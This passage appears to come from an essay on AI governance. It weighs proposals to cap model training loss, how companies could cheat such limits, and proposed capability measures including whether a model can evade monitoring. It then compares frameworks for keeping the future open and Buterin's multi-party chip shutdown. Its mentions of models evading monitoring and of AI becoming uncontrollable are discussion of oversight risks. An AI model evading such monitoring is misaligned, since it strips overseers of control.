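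Taking one step, checking the result and then deciding on the next is close to what Popper recommended. It also partly avoids his objection about forecasting. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for common limits from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He expected powerful new capabilities to appear when models reached a certain score, but admitted, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers can stop below that score without knowing what would appear above it. They would stay there until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

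The score is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

A limit on loss per token can treat equally good models differently, because models vary in how they divide text into tokens, the pieces they process. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on a passage, one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and one that divides it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.8 per token would stop only the second. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for, which seems right.

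On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a harder problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but noted that loss describes a model only after the first stage of training. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to do things like solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4o and o3 both had a loss of about 0.90, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

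*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies would also respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and by using the waiting time to find better training methods. If better methods double training efficiency every six months, the first model trained after a two-year limit could get sixteen times as much out of the same computers, and part of the progress that the limit had held back would arrive all at once.

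In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because they expect auditors to notice crude cheating and think people could improve the standard over time.

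Faisal lists the measures Kaplan would use: a finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already published some of the company's own figures and announced a plan to bring in outside evaluators. Several measures are harder to cheat on than one, and they come closer to the actual danger. But if a model passes two tests and fails the third, somebody has to decide what happens next, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will want to argue about that decision.

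It isn't clear who that somebody would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh but roughly accurate until somebody fills in these details. Without enforcement, every company would have the same reason to cheat as the fish farmers who switched off their filters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the US government to require testing and set a speed limit by law. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules, so a weak federal law would not prevent them from trying a better one.

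The five proposals compare as follows:

| | Does it fix an end state? | Can people reverse it? | Whose knowledge does it use? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia | No, but it assumes that some futures are nearly best | With difficulty, by design | Its designers' at first, then everybody's | MacAskill does not say |
| Long reflection | Not until it ends | Only if the rule for ending it works | Everyone who takes part, perhaps with help from AI | Whoever can vote to end it |
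| Nozick's framework | No | Individuals can leave a community | Each community's own, plus what people learn by comparing | The state that protects the right to leave |
| Defensive acceleration | No | Funding can stop, but inventions remain | Many separate inventors' | Nobody alone |
| Staged limits | No | Limits can move, but methods stay known | Mostly the AI companies' | Any company, by ignoring the limits |

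None of these proposals requires everyone to build the same society, so Popper's warning about rival blueprints mostly doesn't apply to them. The last column is more troubling, because a proposal that anyone can opt out of won't stop a danger that spreads, while preventing people from opting out requires an authority strong enough to hold everyone to the proposal.

### Can general rules keep the future open?

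Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D write that people might deliberately avoid a Choice Transition, but that this "would require a degree of deliberate steering in itself". If AI makes it possible for somebody to take control of a civilization and keep it, the future stays open only while others prevent every such attempt. The long reflection has the same problem, since Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe it as a natural thing to do shortly after a Choice Transition, when somebody is already steering.

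Hayek's distinction between a highway code and an order to drive somewhere suggests a possible way to steer without a fixed destination. A general rule such as the highway code applies to everyone, covers future cases that nobody can list, and mostly forbids actions, so people who follow it can still do very different things. If general rules were enough to keep the future open, nobody would have to choose civilization's course.

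Some rules of this kind look promising, such as Forethought's suggestion to make new global agreements explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson went further in 1789, proposing that every law and constitution expire after about 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. Setting an expiry date does not require predicting what later generations will want, but useful agreements, such as a treaty against biological weapons, would automatically expire along with bad laws.

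A rule can also be general in form only. Hayek mentioned a German tariff of 1902 that set a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres. This description singled out Swiss cattle without naming Switzerland. A limit on AI models that only three companies can build could likewise be, in effect, an order to those companies. Hayek's test was whether people both inside and outside the affected group could accept the distinction. An AI company might accept a limit based on danger if it would also apply to any rival that caught up, but it would have good reason to reject one designed around its own products.

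General rules also can't guarantee variety. People speak about 7,000 languages, and many are dying out, partly because parents raise their children in a more widely spoken one. A government could protect the right to speak any language and still see most of them disappear. To keep all 7,000 alive, it would have to overrule some of the parents, which means commanding a result. Nozick similarly argued that people's free choices will upset any pattern of wealth a government tries to maintain. Someone who wants to keep the future open therefore has to decide whether that means preserving many ways of life or only keeping people free to start new ones. General rules can do much more for that freedom than for preserving variety.

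A rule that forbids anyone to take permanent control would be the hardest to enforce, because its enforcer would have to be stronger than anyone who might try, and would then be well placed to take control itself. Dividing the power reduces this risk. In Buterin's system, all three bodies have to sign before the chips can run. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent. But the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent, and that body could shut down every large AI system in the world by refusing to sign. If any two signatures were enough, a single captured body could no longer cause a shutdown, but two captured bodies could keep the chips running when the third wanted to stop them.

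Buterin's bodies can stop either all the large chips or none, which leaves them far less room for favouritism than an official who grants permits one at a time. Hayek would have approved of that. But they have no general rule for deciding which week to stop the chips, and that may be the most important steering decision anyone ever makes if AI is about to become uncontrollable.
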